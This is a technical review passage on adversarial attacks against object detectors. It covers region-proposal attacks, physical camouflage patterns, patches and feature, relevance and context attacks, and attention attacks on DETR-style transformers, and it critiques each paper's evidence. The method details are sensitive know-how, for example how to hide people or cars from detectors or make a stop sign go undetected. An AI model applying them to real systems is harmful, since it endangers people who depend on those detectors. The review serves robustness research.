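The team presents R-AP as suited to black-box attacks, because most two-stage detectors use one of a few standard RPNs. The results support this only in part. The best single perturbation lowered R-FCN to 52.0%, and the sum of all five at half strength lowered it by 13 points, while the VGG-16 model lost 54 points under its own perturbation. The sum's advantage probably does not come from its size, since it is only about 12% larger than a single perturbation if the five are unrelated.

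Chow and colleagues later ran R-AP on their own Faster R-CNN, where it lowered mAP from 67.37% to 4.78%. DAG, which targets the second stage's class scores, did slightly more damage, so attacking the proposals gave no advantage in this test. R-AP's perturbations were faint, but enlarging the attacked images from 600 to 700 pixels a side raised mAP to 53.21%.

These tests measure only the final detections, so the cause of the damage is uncertain. The RPN and the second stage use the same backbone features, so a perturbation computed on the RPN may also disturb the features that the second stage classifies. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the second stage the attacked features and the regions proposed for the clean image.

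### G-UAP: one pattern for every image

R-AP needs a new perturbation for each image, whereas the universal attack G-UAP uses a single pattern $\delta$ and tries to make the RPN mistake objects for background. Larsen (2022), in *A Survey on Attacks and Defenses Targeting Region Proposals in Object Detectors*, describes how it approximates the RPN's scores on each training image $x_i$:

$$\ell_{\text{obj}}(x_i+\delta)\approx \ell_{\text{obj}}(x_i)+J_{\text{obj}}(x_i)\,\delta,\qquad \ell_{\text{bg}}(x_i+\delta)\approx \ell_{\text{bg}}(x_i)+J_{\text{bg}}(x_i)\,\delta$$

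The object and background scores are $\ell_{\text{obj}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bg}}$, and each matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of those scores with respect to the pixels. The attack searches for a pattern that brings the object scores close to 0 and the background scores close to 1. Unlike R-AP, it is not designed to move the boxes.

According to Larsen, an adversarial pattern can make the region proposal network (RPN) label every region as background, which leaves the classifier nothing to label. However, the RPN in the original Faster R-CNN passes on the 300 highest-ranked regions however low their scores are. A pattern that lowered every score in the same proportion would therefore not change which regions reach the classifier. To hide objects, the pattern must lower the scores of regions on objects more than those of other regions, or it must also damage the features that the classifier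 uses.

### Universal Physical Camouflage

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, attacked the RPN and the second stage in turn. Their attack produces patterns for clothing or car paint that are meant to work on any person or car. It keeps each pattern close to an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of a dog, so that it looks like decoration. The loss for the RPN is

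$$L_{\text{rpn}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\,\mathcal{L}(s_i, y_{\text{bg}}) + s_i\,\lVert d_i-\Delta d_i\rVert_1\right]$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(s_i, y_{\text{bg}})$ is the distance between region $i$'s score and the background value. The other term is small when the region's coordinates $d_i$ match a distorted target $\Delta d_i$. Multiplying it by $s_i$ focuses the attack on the boxes that the RPN scores as most likely to hold an object.

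The optimisation has two steps:

1. For the first 100 iterations, it attacks only the RPN, to reduce the number of good proposals.
2. It then adds losses for the second stage's class scores and boxes, and continues until the pattern fools the detector on 95% of the training images or reaches 2,000 iterations.

Huang and colleagues attack the RPN first because they consider it impractical to mislead the classifier on an enormous number of candidates at once. In the second step, they attack a dense set of proposals, as DAG does, because new candidates could otherwise replace the ones already attacked.

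They tested the patterns on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes, with 18 camera positions and three light levels. Eight patterns covered different parts of each person's clothing. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN still recognised the person, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. "Classifier only" leaves out the RPN and box losses, and "No stretching" leaves out the simulated deformation of the clothes.

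| Backbone and attack | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, no pattern | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| VGG-16, full attack | 7% | 4% | 46% |
| VGG-16, classifier only | 18% | 6% | 54% |
| VGG-16, no stretching | 66% | 33% | 76% |
| ResNet-101, no pattern | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ResNet-101, full attack | 11% | 6% | 56% |
| ResNet-101, classifier only | 30% | 16% | 65% |
| ResNet-101, no stretching | 73% | 42% | 86% |

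The full attack was stronger than the attack on the classifier alone in all six comparisons, by 2 to 19 points. The classifier-only attack leaves out both the region proposal network (RPN) loss and the second stage's box loss, so the RPN's share of the gain is unknown. Simulating how clothes stretch made a much larger difference, up to 62 points.

In videos of volunteers wearing the printed patterns, the detector recognised 15% to 34% of their appearances, depending on the clip. Painted-looking patterns on two real cars reduced recognition from 100% to 24% in photographs and 26% in video frames. The patterns worked less well in poor light and at larger distances or angles.

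In the video frames that the team shows, the detector labels people as dogs. The RPN must have proposed a region on each of these people for the detector to label it. So the attack succeeded in those frames by misleading the classifier, even though its first step aimed to remove such regions.

### DPatch: drawing proposals to a patch

An attacker can try to draw the RPN's proposals elsewhere rather than suppress those on objects. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) placed a small square pattern in the corner of the image, away from most objects. They optimised it with the detector's ordinary training loss but replaced the correct answers with a single entry, the patch, labelled as a class such as "tv", so that the loss was lowest when the detector found only the patch.

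On PASCAL VOC 2007, a 20 × 20 pixel "tv" patch lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 75.10% to 0.98%. The effect varied greatly with the patch's class, as a "cow" patch lowered mAP to 0.38% and a "boat" patch to 33.50%. The patch's position made little difference. With a "bike" patch, mAP was about 25% whether the patch stayed in the corner or moved around the image.

To explain the effect, Liu and colleagues counted how often the regions the detector selected fell in each part of the image. The regions were spread widely without the patch but gathered around it when it was present. The researchers conclude that the patch takes up nearly all the regions and leaves none for the real objects.

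The counts are consistent with this, but they do not show that every region on the real objects disappeared. To push those regions out of Faster R-CNN's selection, the patch would have to attract about 300 higher-ranked regions. It could also lower the objects' scores directly, but only where the RPN's window includes the patch. With VGG-16's 228-pixel window, a corner patch cannot lower scores on the far side of a large image. ResNet-101, which the team used in its main tests, has much wider windows, so either mechanism is possible with it.

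A more serious flaw in DPatch, according to *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), is that Liu and colleagues never limited the patch's pixels to the valid range. Their patches could contain colours that no image file, screen or printer can produce. The same paper found that the DPatch loss does not easily yield valid patches, and that its own method produces much stronger ones.

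The invalid pixels may also explain why DPatch transfers surprisingly well between detectors. A patch made on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%, while a targeted patch made on YOLO itself lowered it to 1.85%. A patch much brighter than white could overwhelm almost any detector, whether or not it has a proposal stage, so these results are poor evidence of what a real patch can do to region proposals.

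### Do the attacks transfer to one-stage detectors?

In Chow's tests, images that R-AP altered to attack Faster R-CNN had little effect on SSD and YOLO. They lowered SSD300 only from 76.11% to 75.77%, and the main YOLOv3 model from 83.43% to 81.80%. A larger effect was plausible because SSD and YOLO, though they have no proposal stage, predict scores and boxes for anchors in a single pass, as an RPN does.

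Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, set out to improve on this. They suspected that attacks on the RPN's final outputs fit that one network too closely, so they attacked its internal features instead. Their loss is the average cosine similarity between the features of the original image, $f_i$, and those of the altered image, $f'_i$, over three layers:

$$L_f=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{f_i\cdot f'_i}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f'_i\rVert}$$

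The similarity is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The attack minimises this similarity to make the features as different as possible, without aiming for any particular error. It takes up to 20 steps and can change each pixel by up to 15 of its 256 brightness levels, nearly twice the usual limit of 8.

The team used 1,000 COCO images to compare this loss with losses for the RPN's scores and box shapes. All the perturbations in the table come from an RPN with a VGG-16 backbone. The figures are mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

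| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 47 | 58 | 41 | 40 |
| None (random noise) | 45 | 55 | 39 | 38 |
| Scores | 2 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| Box shapes | 2 | 22 | 29 | 27 |
| Scores and box shapes | 2 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| Features | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Features and scores | 0 | 8 | 14 | 15 |

Perturbations made with any of the losses nearly disabled the detector that supplied the RPN, but only the feature loss transferred strongly to SSD and YOLOv3. Adding the score loss to it weakened the transfer. The contrast was even clearer with perturbations from a ResNet-50 RPN. YOLOv3 scored 38% with the score loss, the same as with random noise, and 17% with the feature loss.

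Attacking scores and box shapes together did no better than attacking scores alone. The shape loss has the same exponential form as in the attack with background patches, and may fade in the same way as the boxes move.

TransRPN's name is somewhat misleading because, with VGG-16, the three layers it attacks belong to the backbone, which computes features before the RPN scores any anchor. The strong results on SSD and YOLO are therefore evidence that damage to general image features transfers. The losses aimed at the RPN's own outputs, objectness scores and offsets, transferred much less.

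Larsen's review of 16 attacks on region proposals and box prediction concludes that several transfer well, and that box regression is a weakness shared by one-stage and two-stage detectors. The review places TransRPN among the attacks that push boxes away from their objects. But in TransRPN's own comparison, the shape loss was much less effective than the feature loss on other detectors, so TransRPN's success does not support Larsen's claim of a shared weakness in box regression.

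Having an RPN evidently did not make Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone easier to fool with camouflage patterns made on another Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues made the patterns on a version with a VGG-16 backbone and tested them on other detectors, using walking virtual people. Without the patterns, the ResNet-50 model, YOLOv3 and YOLOv2 all recognised everyone. With the patterns, the ResNet-50 model still recognised 85% of the people, compared with 69% for YOLOv3 and 59% for YOLOv2. SSD with a VGG-16 backbone fell from 75% to 13%, possibly because it shared the backbone or the training images with the attacked model.

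A shared backbone does not guarantee transfer either. TransRPN's perturbations from a ResNet-50 RPN lowered SSD with ResNet-50 from 42% to 31%, and SSD with VGG-16 from 41% to 21%. None of these transfer tests includes an anchor-free detector such as YOLOv8, which lacks the anchors that the RPN shares with older one-stage models. Li and colleagues left such detectors for future work.

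## Internal features, relevance maps and context

TransRPN's perturbations worked on SSD and YOLOv3 probably because they damaged the backbone's features, which every later stage uses. Each cell of a feature array holds up to several hundred numbers, which respond to simple things such as edges and colours in the early layers and to larger patterns such as wheels or faces in the deeper layers. Detectors with very different heads often use the same backbone design, and many start from the same pretrained weights, so an attack that damages one detector's features may also damage another's.

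Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much a shared backbone matters. They attacked the full training loss of a Faster R-CNN on 1,000 driving photographs, using 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, then ran other detectors on the altered images. RetinaNet is a single-stage detector, and PVT and Swin-T are transformer backbones. The mAP here is probably averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, since the scores on clean images are about 30%.

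| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (attacked) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 |

The detector with the same backbone but a different head lost nearly all of its accuracy, while the one with the same head but a transformer backbone kept more than half. The attack also transferred in the other direction, as images made on the ResNet-50 RetinaNet lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN to 0.34%. This transfer was a by-product, because the attack did not target the features.

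### Following a perturbation through the stages

Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, in *DetectorDetective*, built a tool that displays what happens inside a Faster R-CNN when it processes a clean image and an attacked copy. The backbone in this version produces features at five scales, from fine to coarse. The tool shows these features, then the objectness scores and box offsets from the RPN, then the final detections. Three of their examples fail in different ways:

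| Failure | Backbone features | Region proposals | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| False objects around a kite | Responses scattered over the sky instead of only on the kite | Objectness high in the sky | Several objects in empty sky |
| A train's box moves | Finest scale looks almost the same | Box offsets at the coarsest scale differ | Train detected in the wrong place |
| A bear becomes a dog | Finest scale responds less to the lower half of the face | Objectness at the coarsest scale looks almost the same | Box in place, wrong label |

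In the kite image, the damage is visible from the first stage, and each later stage passes it on. The damage to the train image first becomes visible in the RPN's output, but it must already be present in the backbone's features, since the RPN receives no other input. The change in those features must be too small or too spread out to notice in a picture. The comparison covers only three images, judged by eye, so it illustrates how an error can pass through the detector but gives little evidence of how often each pattern occurs.

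### UEA: scrambling the features of objects

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, were among the first to attack a detector's features deliberately. Their attack, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), also replaces the usual step-by-step search with a generator, a second neural network trained to turn any image into an attacked version in a single pass.

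The training loss for the generator has four terms. Two keep the result close to the original: a penalty on the size of the change, and a term from a discriminator, a further network that tries to tell altered images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The other two terms do the attacking. One is DAG's class loss, which pushes each of Faster R-CNN's proposals towards a random wrong class. The other acts on the features:

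$$L_{\text{fea}} = \sum_{m}\left\lVert A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $X_m$ is the array of features in layer $m$, and $R_m$ is an array of random values that Wei and colleagues drew once and kept fixed. Minimising the loss pulls the features towards these random values. The weights $A_m$, which multiply the difference cell by cell (the symbol $\circ$), concentrate the damage on objects. To compute a pixel's weight, the attack adds up the objectness scores of all the region proposals that cover it and divides by the total number of proposals. Suppose there are 300 proposals. If 60 of them cover a pixel on a person, each with a score of 0.9, that pixel's weight is 0.18. If three cover a pixel of sky, each with a score of 0.1, its weight is 0.001, so an equal change in the features counts 180 times as much on the person.

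Wei and colleagues used two middle layers of the VGG-16 backbone. They trained the generator against Faster R-CNN on 5,011 PASCAL VOC images, then tested the results on Faster R-CNN and on SSD300, which the attack had not used:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN mAP | SSD300 mAP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.68 | n/a |
| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 seconds |
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 seconds |

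UEA is nearly a thousand times faster, not counting the time to train the generator. This speed makes it practical for video, where an attacker may have to alter every frame. On the ImageNet VID video dataset, UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 0.43 to 0.03 and SSD300's from 0.50 to 0.06.

The difference in transfer is just as large, but DAG stops as soon as it has fooled every proposal, in one case after a single step. Its perturbations can therefore be very faint, which puts them at a disadvantage on another detector. An ablation partly addresses this problem with the comparison. Wei and colleagues also trained the generator without the feature loss and charted the results by class. It still worked about as well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300, so the feature loss accounts for much of the transfer. They did not test the feature loss alone, but TransRPN did, and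 adding a score loss made transfer worse.

Wei and colleagues expect UEA to work on most detectors, since most have a feature network. But both detectors they tested use VGG-16, so their experiment doesn't show that UEA works on detectors with other feature networks.

### RAD: attacking the pixels a detector relies on

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, looked for something that detectors with different backbones share and chose the relevance map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to a detection. For a stop sign, the maps of three different detectors highlight roughly the same parts. They reasoned that an attack that destroys the map on one detector should also disturb the others.

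Nguyen and colleagues list the relevance map as a component under attack, but it is not a part of the detector. An analyst computes it afterwards by working backwards from the output. (The attention maps of a transformer, by contrast, are part of the detector's own computation.) The calculation begins with a relevance value for each class output. For a single target class $t$ and class probabilities $y$, these are

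$$R_t = y_t(1-y_t), \qquad R_n = -y_n y_t \quad \text{for every other class } n$$

In the earlier softmax example, the car had probabilities of 0.87 for "car", 0.12 for "truck" and 0.02 for background. Its starting values are about 0.11, −0.10 and −0.02, which are the slopes of the car probability with respect to the three raw scores. Evidence for "car" therefore counts as positive, and evidence for "truck" or background counts as negative.

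Each unit in the network then hands its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^{+}_{n,m}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^{+}_{n',m}}\, R_m^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_n$ is the output of unit $n$ in layer $l$, and $w^{+}_{n,m}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $m$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. If a unit with a relevance of 0.12 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 0.09 and 0.03. (Layers whose values can be negative need a slightly different rule.) Repeating this down to the first layer gives a relevance value for every pixel.

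The attack, called RAD, computes one relevance map for the 20 most confident boxes together and changes the image to suppress that map. It takes ten steps and can change each pixel by up to 16 of its 256 brightness levels. In each step, it averages the gradient over several progressively darker copies of the image, a technique for improving transfer that came from attacks on classifiers.

The team made the perturbations on YOLOv3 and tested them on all 5,000 COCO validation images. The table shows mAP for five of the nine detectors, in per cent and averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The noise column gives results after resizing the images and adding random noise, and "box size" is an attack on the boxes' width and height.

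| Detector | Clean | Noise | Box size | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 33.2 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

All three attacks severely reduce YOLOv3's accuracy, and RAD transfers best to every other detector. The abstract's claim that mAP more than halved on all eight of them is slightly too strong, since it holds for only six, and EfficientDet kept 65% of its accuracy. Noise and resizing also account for a good part of the lost accuracy, including 9 of the 24 points that Faster R-CNN lost.

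The comparison with DAG is fairer than the one in the UEA paper, because DAG uses RAD's update rule here instead of its original small steps. Averaging over darker copies explains only part of RAD's lead. Without it, RAD left Faster R-CNN at 20.5%, still below DAG's 23.4%.

RAD still depends on the class scores, because its relevance map has to start from some output. Starting from the boxes' sizes instead left Faster R-CNN at 32.5%, no worse than with noise. RAD may therefore be a more effective way than DAG to lower class scores, rather than an attack on something very different. The claim that detectors share relevance maps is also based on example pictures, with no measurement of how similar the maps are.

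Another result seems to contradict the importance of the backbone. Perturbations made on Mask R-CNN left Faster R-CNN at 26.5%, although both models had the same backbone here, while those made on YOLOv3, which had a different one, left it at 17.0%. But these figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. On the Mask R-CNN images, Cascade Mask R-CNN, which also outlines the objects it detects, kept a detection mAP of 33.1% but an outline mAP of only 11.1%. The two scores were much closer on clean images (45.7% and 39.4%) and on the YOLOv3 images (22.3% and 18.6%). It is therefore unclear which detector is best for making perturbations.

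### Recent feature attacks

Feature attacks are now well established in image classification. The 2026 review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* describes more than half a dozen. Feature Importance-aware Attack, for example, weights each feature by the average gradient of the output with respect to that feature, so that the attack concentrates on features that matter for the object. UEA's weights serve the same purpose but come from the proposals.

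Recent patch attacks also target both a detector's outputs and its deep features. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) argues that output attacks overfit the surrogate's decision boundaries, and combines one with a feature attack because the two complement each other. UEA's ablation supports this but TransRPN's does not, possibly because UEA's compares the combination with the class loss alone, while TransRPN's compares it with the feature loss alone.

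*AdvSerial* (2026) attacks roadside pedestrian detectors by suppressing semantic features, but its patches often transferred poorly to other types of detector. A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded in 87.05% of cases on YOLOv2, but patches made on the three YOLO models tested succeeded in only 3.81% to 29.90% of cases on Faster R-CNN. Patches made on Deformable DETR, a faster-training variant of DETR, succeeded in about 74% of cases on YOLO models, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded in 16% to 62% of cases on Deformable DETR. The paper attributes these results to differences in heads and training objectives, whereas Chen, Monteuuis and Petit emphasize the backbone. The YOLO models and Faster R-CNN normally differ in all of these, so this test cannot separate the two explanations. The newest YOLO model tested was YOLOv5.

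Shared features could become a larger target as developers build more systems on foundation models, which are large networks trained once and reused for many tasks. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) disrupt only such a model's features, without using a loss for any particular task, and then measure the damage on several tasks that depend on those features.

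### Context and the CAP attack

Features at an object's location also describe its surroundings. In the RPN with VGG-16, each cell depends on an area 228 pixels wide, so most of what influences the cell at the centre of a 60-pixel bottle lies outside the bottle. This context usually helps the detector. For example, a small round shape is more likely to be a sports ball on a tennis court than on a dinner table. But context also lets an attacker affect an object without changing its pixels, as with the background patches that displaced boxes.

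*Contextual Adversarial Attacks For Object Detection* (Zhang, Zhou and Li, 2020) describes CAP, a method that attacks context. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it damages the area around a region of interest, lowering the object scores there and raising the background score. CAP reduced mAP and recall to almost 0.00% in tests on PASCAL VOC and COCO. It needs no hand-drawn boxes, and it also worked on weakly supervised detectors, which learn from image labels without boxes.

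A result of almost zero is weak evidence about the role of context, however, because CAP can change every pixel, including those on the objects. Attacks that ignore context also come close to zero when they can change every pixel. Measuring what context contributes requires either an attack that leaves the target object unchanged or a comparison of two attacks that differ only in their use of context.

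### CAT: adding helper objects

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) made the second kind of comparison in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. Their attack, CAT, tries to change an object's label without seeing the detector's internals. It also changes other objects in the picture, called helpers, so that the scene suits the false label.

The attacker first counts how often classes appear together in a large collection of photographs. The result is a table of probabilities $p(c_j \mid c_i)$, the chance of seeing class $c_j$ given that $c_i$ is present, along with typical distances and relative sizes. Suppose a photograph shows two birds and the attacker wants the detector to call one of them a table. Chairs go with tables more often than any other class, with a probability of 0.46. CAT then proceeds as follows:

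1. It perturbs the image so that the surrogates label the first bird a table, and sends the image to the target detector.
2. If that fails, it makes the second bird a chair as well and tries again.
3. If that fails too, it adds a chair where there is no object, at a typical distance from the table and of a typical size.
4. It continues until the attack succeeds or it has used five helpers.

The perturbations come from TOG's mislabelling loss, computed on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together. Cai and colleagues used 500 images with two to six objects from each of two collections, and counted a success when the target detector reported the false class with an IoU above 0.3 with the object. They also ran a control that chose the helpers' labels and positions at random. These are success rates in per cent on PASCAL VOC images, with pixel changes of up to 20 brightness levels:

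| Target detector | No helpers | Random helpers | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 24.0 | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| Libra R-CNN | 21.4 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| FoveaBox | 34.4 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| FreeAnchor | 41.8 | 54.4 | 56.6 |
| DETR | 14.4 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 37.6 | 52.6 | 58.4 |

CAT beats the attack without helpers by 17 points on average, but random helpers account for 11 of those points. On COCO, the gain is 12 points, and random helpers account for 9. Plausible context therefore adds only about 5 points on the first collection and 3 on COCO.

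Helpers of any kind may work so well simply because they give the attacker more attempts. The attack starts with no helpers and stops at the first success, so if the first perturbation fails, the attacker can try up to five more. Cai and colleagues do not describe testing this by giving an attack without helpers the same number of attempts.

Choosing sensible helper objects should matter more when a system explicitly checks whether the detected objects belong together, as the defence in *Connecting the Dots* (2020) does. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) counts an attack as successful only if the object gets the false label and the result passes such a check. *GLOW* (2024) also accounts for the layout of the whole scene. Hiding an object needs less of this planning, since a street with one car fewer is still plausible. In *ADC* (2021), attacks that changed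 only the target object's own region hid it in 88.63% of cases, relabelled it in 66.74% and made a new object appear in 34.54%.

### Attacking one object through another

Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, perturbed one object to disrupt detection of another that does not overlap it, for example a sandwich to hide a bottle. Their concern is that the attacker can deny any harmful intent. Someone who puts a strange sticker on a bench can call it art, even if it makes a car's detector miss a nearby stop sign.

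They used TOG with full access to five detectors, and limited the changes to the box of a randomly chosen object. Inside that box the pixels could take any value. An attack succeeded if it disrupted the target at thresholds of 0.3 for both IoU and confidence. Li and Shafto chart the success rates without printing them, but the coefficients and standard errors of their regressions imply approximately these values after 200 steps:

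| Detector | Backbone | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 32% | 15% | 8% |
| SSD512 | VGG-16 | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 6% | 3% | 6% |

The vanishing attack lowers objectness in YOLOv3 and changes the class scores in SSD. It works equally well on both, so having a separate objectness score makes no visible difference here.

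Li and Shafto conclude that two-stage detectors are more robust and recommend them for security-critical uses. RetinaNet is an exception, since it has one stage but resists attacks about as well as the two-stage detectors. They attribute this to its training loss, which gives less weight to easy background examples. The backbone may be a simpler explanation. All three resistant detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid, which combines features at several scales, while YOLOv3 and SSD have other backbones. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences, so it is weak support for choosing a detector by its number of stages.

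Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker chooses which objects to target and perturb. Li and Shafto selected targets with a confidence below 0.5 and perturbed nearby objects that filled more than a quarter of the image. Vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD, and untargeted attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on the other three detectors. But these targets were easy, because an object detected with a confidence of 0.45 disappears once its confidence falls by a little over 0.15.

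Perturbing an arbitrary square also worked. The vanishing attack succeeded almost every time on YOLOv3 and SSD when the square's sides were more than half as long as the image's and it lay very close to the target. For most combinations of detector and attack, perturbing a square of background was more effective than perturbing a real object of the same size at the same distance, so an attacker who uses a real object to make the attack look innocent usually has to accept a lower success rate. Limiting the changes to 5% of the pixel range reduced success only slightly.

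## Attention in transformer detectors

In DETR and its successors, information from one part of the image can change how the detector represents any other part. The attention weights control this exchange, so attackers can also target them.

### Tokens, attention and object queries

DETR's backbone produces one feature cell for every 32 × 32 pixels, so the 640-pixel street photograph becomes a 20 × 20 grid. DETR treats each cell's features as a token, a list of 256 numbers, and adds a code for the cell's position. The 400 tokens then pass through six encoder layers.

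Each encoder layer derives three lists of numbers from every token $t$, called its query $q_t$, key $k_t$ and value $v_t$. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens and uses the results to average their values:

$$z_{ts}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad A_{ts}=\frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{s'}e^{z_{ts'}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists, $z_{ts}$ is a raw attention score and $A_{ts}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$. The layer adds the output $o_t$ to the token's own features. Suppose that only four other tokens matter to a token on the person's shoulder, and that they lie on the face, the torso, the pavement and the sky. If their raw scores are 3, 1, 0 and −1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the shoulder token receives information mostly from the face. Eight attention heads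 do this in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

The decoder then takes 100 object queries, which are the same for every image. The queries attend to the encoder's output and to one another, and a small network turns each one into a box with a class or "no object". During training, each true object is matched to a different prediction so that the total cost is as low as possible. A pair's cost is lower when the predicted probability of the correct class is higher and when the predicted box is closer to the true one.

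The object queries attend to one another, so one query can suppress a duplicate prediction from another. Carion and colleagues checked this by applying NMS after each decoder layer. NMS improved the predictions of the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information, but slightly lowered accuracy after the last. Attackers therefore have no proposals to divert and no NMS to overload, but they can still flood RT-DETR, a fast DETR variant, with false objects.

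### Global and deformable attention

In the original DETR every token attends to every other, which takes 400 × 400 = 160,000 weights per head for the street photograph. Doubling the resolution of the grid multiplies that number by 16. Deformable DETR and a later model based on it, DINO, use deformable attention instead, in which each token reads from only a few points:

$$o_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{tk}\,v(p_t+\Delta p_{tk})$$

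The layer predicts the offsets $\Delta p_{tk}$ relative to the token's position $p_t$, as well as the weights $A_{tk}$. With $K=4$ points, 400 tokens need 1,600 weights per head. Unlike standard attention, the layer computes the offsets and weights from token $t$ alone, without comparing it with the keys of other tokens. An attacker therefore cannot raise the weight of a token elsewhere in the image by changing its key.

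### Attacks on the output

The simplest way to attack a transformer detector is to treat it like any other and raise the errors in its output. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, do this with an attack called AFOG. Its loss adds a class term and a box term, both measured against the detector's own predictions for the clean image. What sets it apart is a weighting map $W$ that it learns together with the perturbation $P$:

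$$x'_k=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x+W_k\odot P_k\right)$$

The map starts at 1 for every pixel. At each step, AFOG uses the gradient of the loss to update both the map and the perturbation, so the perturbation grows where it does the most damage. The paper calls the map "adversarial attention", but it is part of the attack and separate from the detector's own attention weights. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, and AFOG changes about 97% of the pixels, so the perturbation is only partly concentrated in the most damaging areas.

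In ten steps, AFOG lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) on COCO from 42.1% to 4.1%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Of the twelve transformer detectors tested, DETA and AlignDETR kept the highest mAP, at 25.6% and 18.1%. Most of the damage comes from the ordinary output loss. Removing the learned map weakened the attack by 15% on average, which would raise a detector's mAP from 4.1% to roughly 4.8%. AFOG also reduced YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which have no transformer, to about 2% on PASCAL VOC.

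A vanishing version, AFOG-V, uses an empty list of objects as its target, as TOG does. It was stronger than the basic attack on 11 of the 12 detectors and left DETA at 3.7% and AlignDETR at 1.6%. The exception was DETR-R50, at 4.5%. This may be partly because Carion and colleagues, to raise mAP, evaluate DETR by replacing every "no object" prediction with the next most likely class, so raising the "no object" score does not by itself remove a box from the calculation.

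Yahn and colleagues also examined DETR-R50's encoder attention during the attack. On a clean image, a token on an elephant attends to the rest of the elephant. By the eighth step of the attack, that pattern had disappeared, but it remained in two images where the attack failed. They call the change "catastrophic forgetting", a term that normally refers to a network losing what it learned when it is trained further, although the weights here are frozen. Attention and detections break down together in these images, but this doesn't establish whether either causes the other, since damaged features would disrupt both.

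Perturbations made on convolutional detectors do much less harm to transformer detectors. In results that Yahn and colleagues collected from other papers, DAG and UEA images made on Faster R-CNN left DETR-R50 at about 28.5% and a detector with a Swin transformer backbone at 50.7%, with twice AFOG's budget. A feature attack did the most damage to DETR-R50, leaving it at 12.7%, which is consistent with how feature attacks transfer among convolutional detectors. *Corrupting Attention*, a 2026 paper on a direct attention attack, reports that *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found a similar pattern with an attack that uses the losses of DETR's intermediate decoder layers. Perturbations transferred readily among DETR variants but far less well to Faster R-CNN.

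### Patches that draw attention

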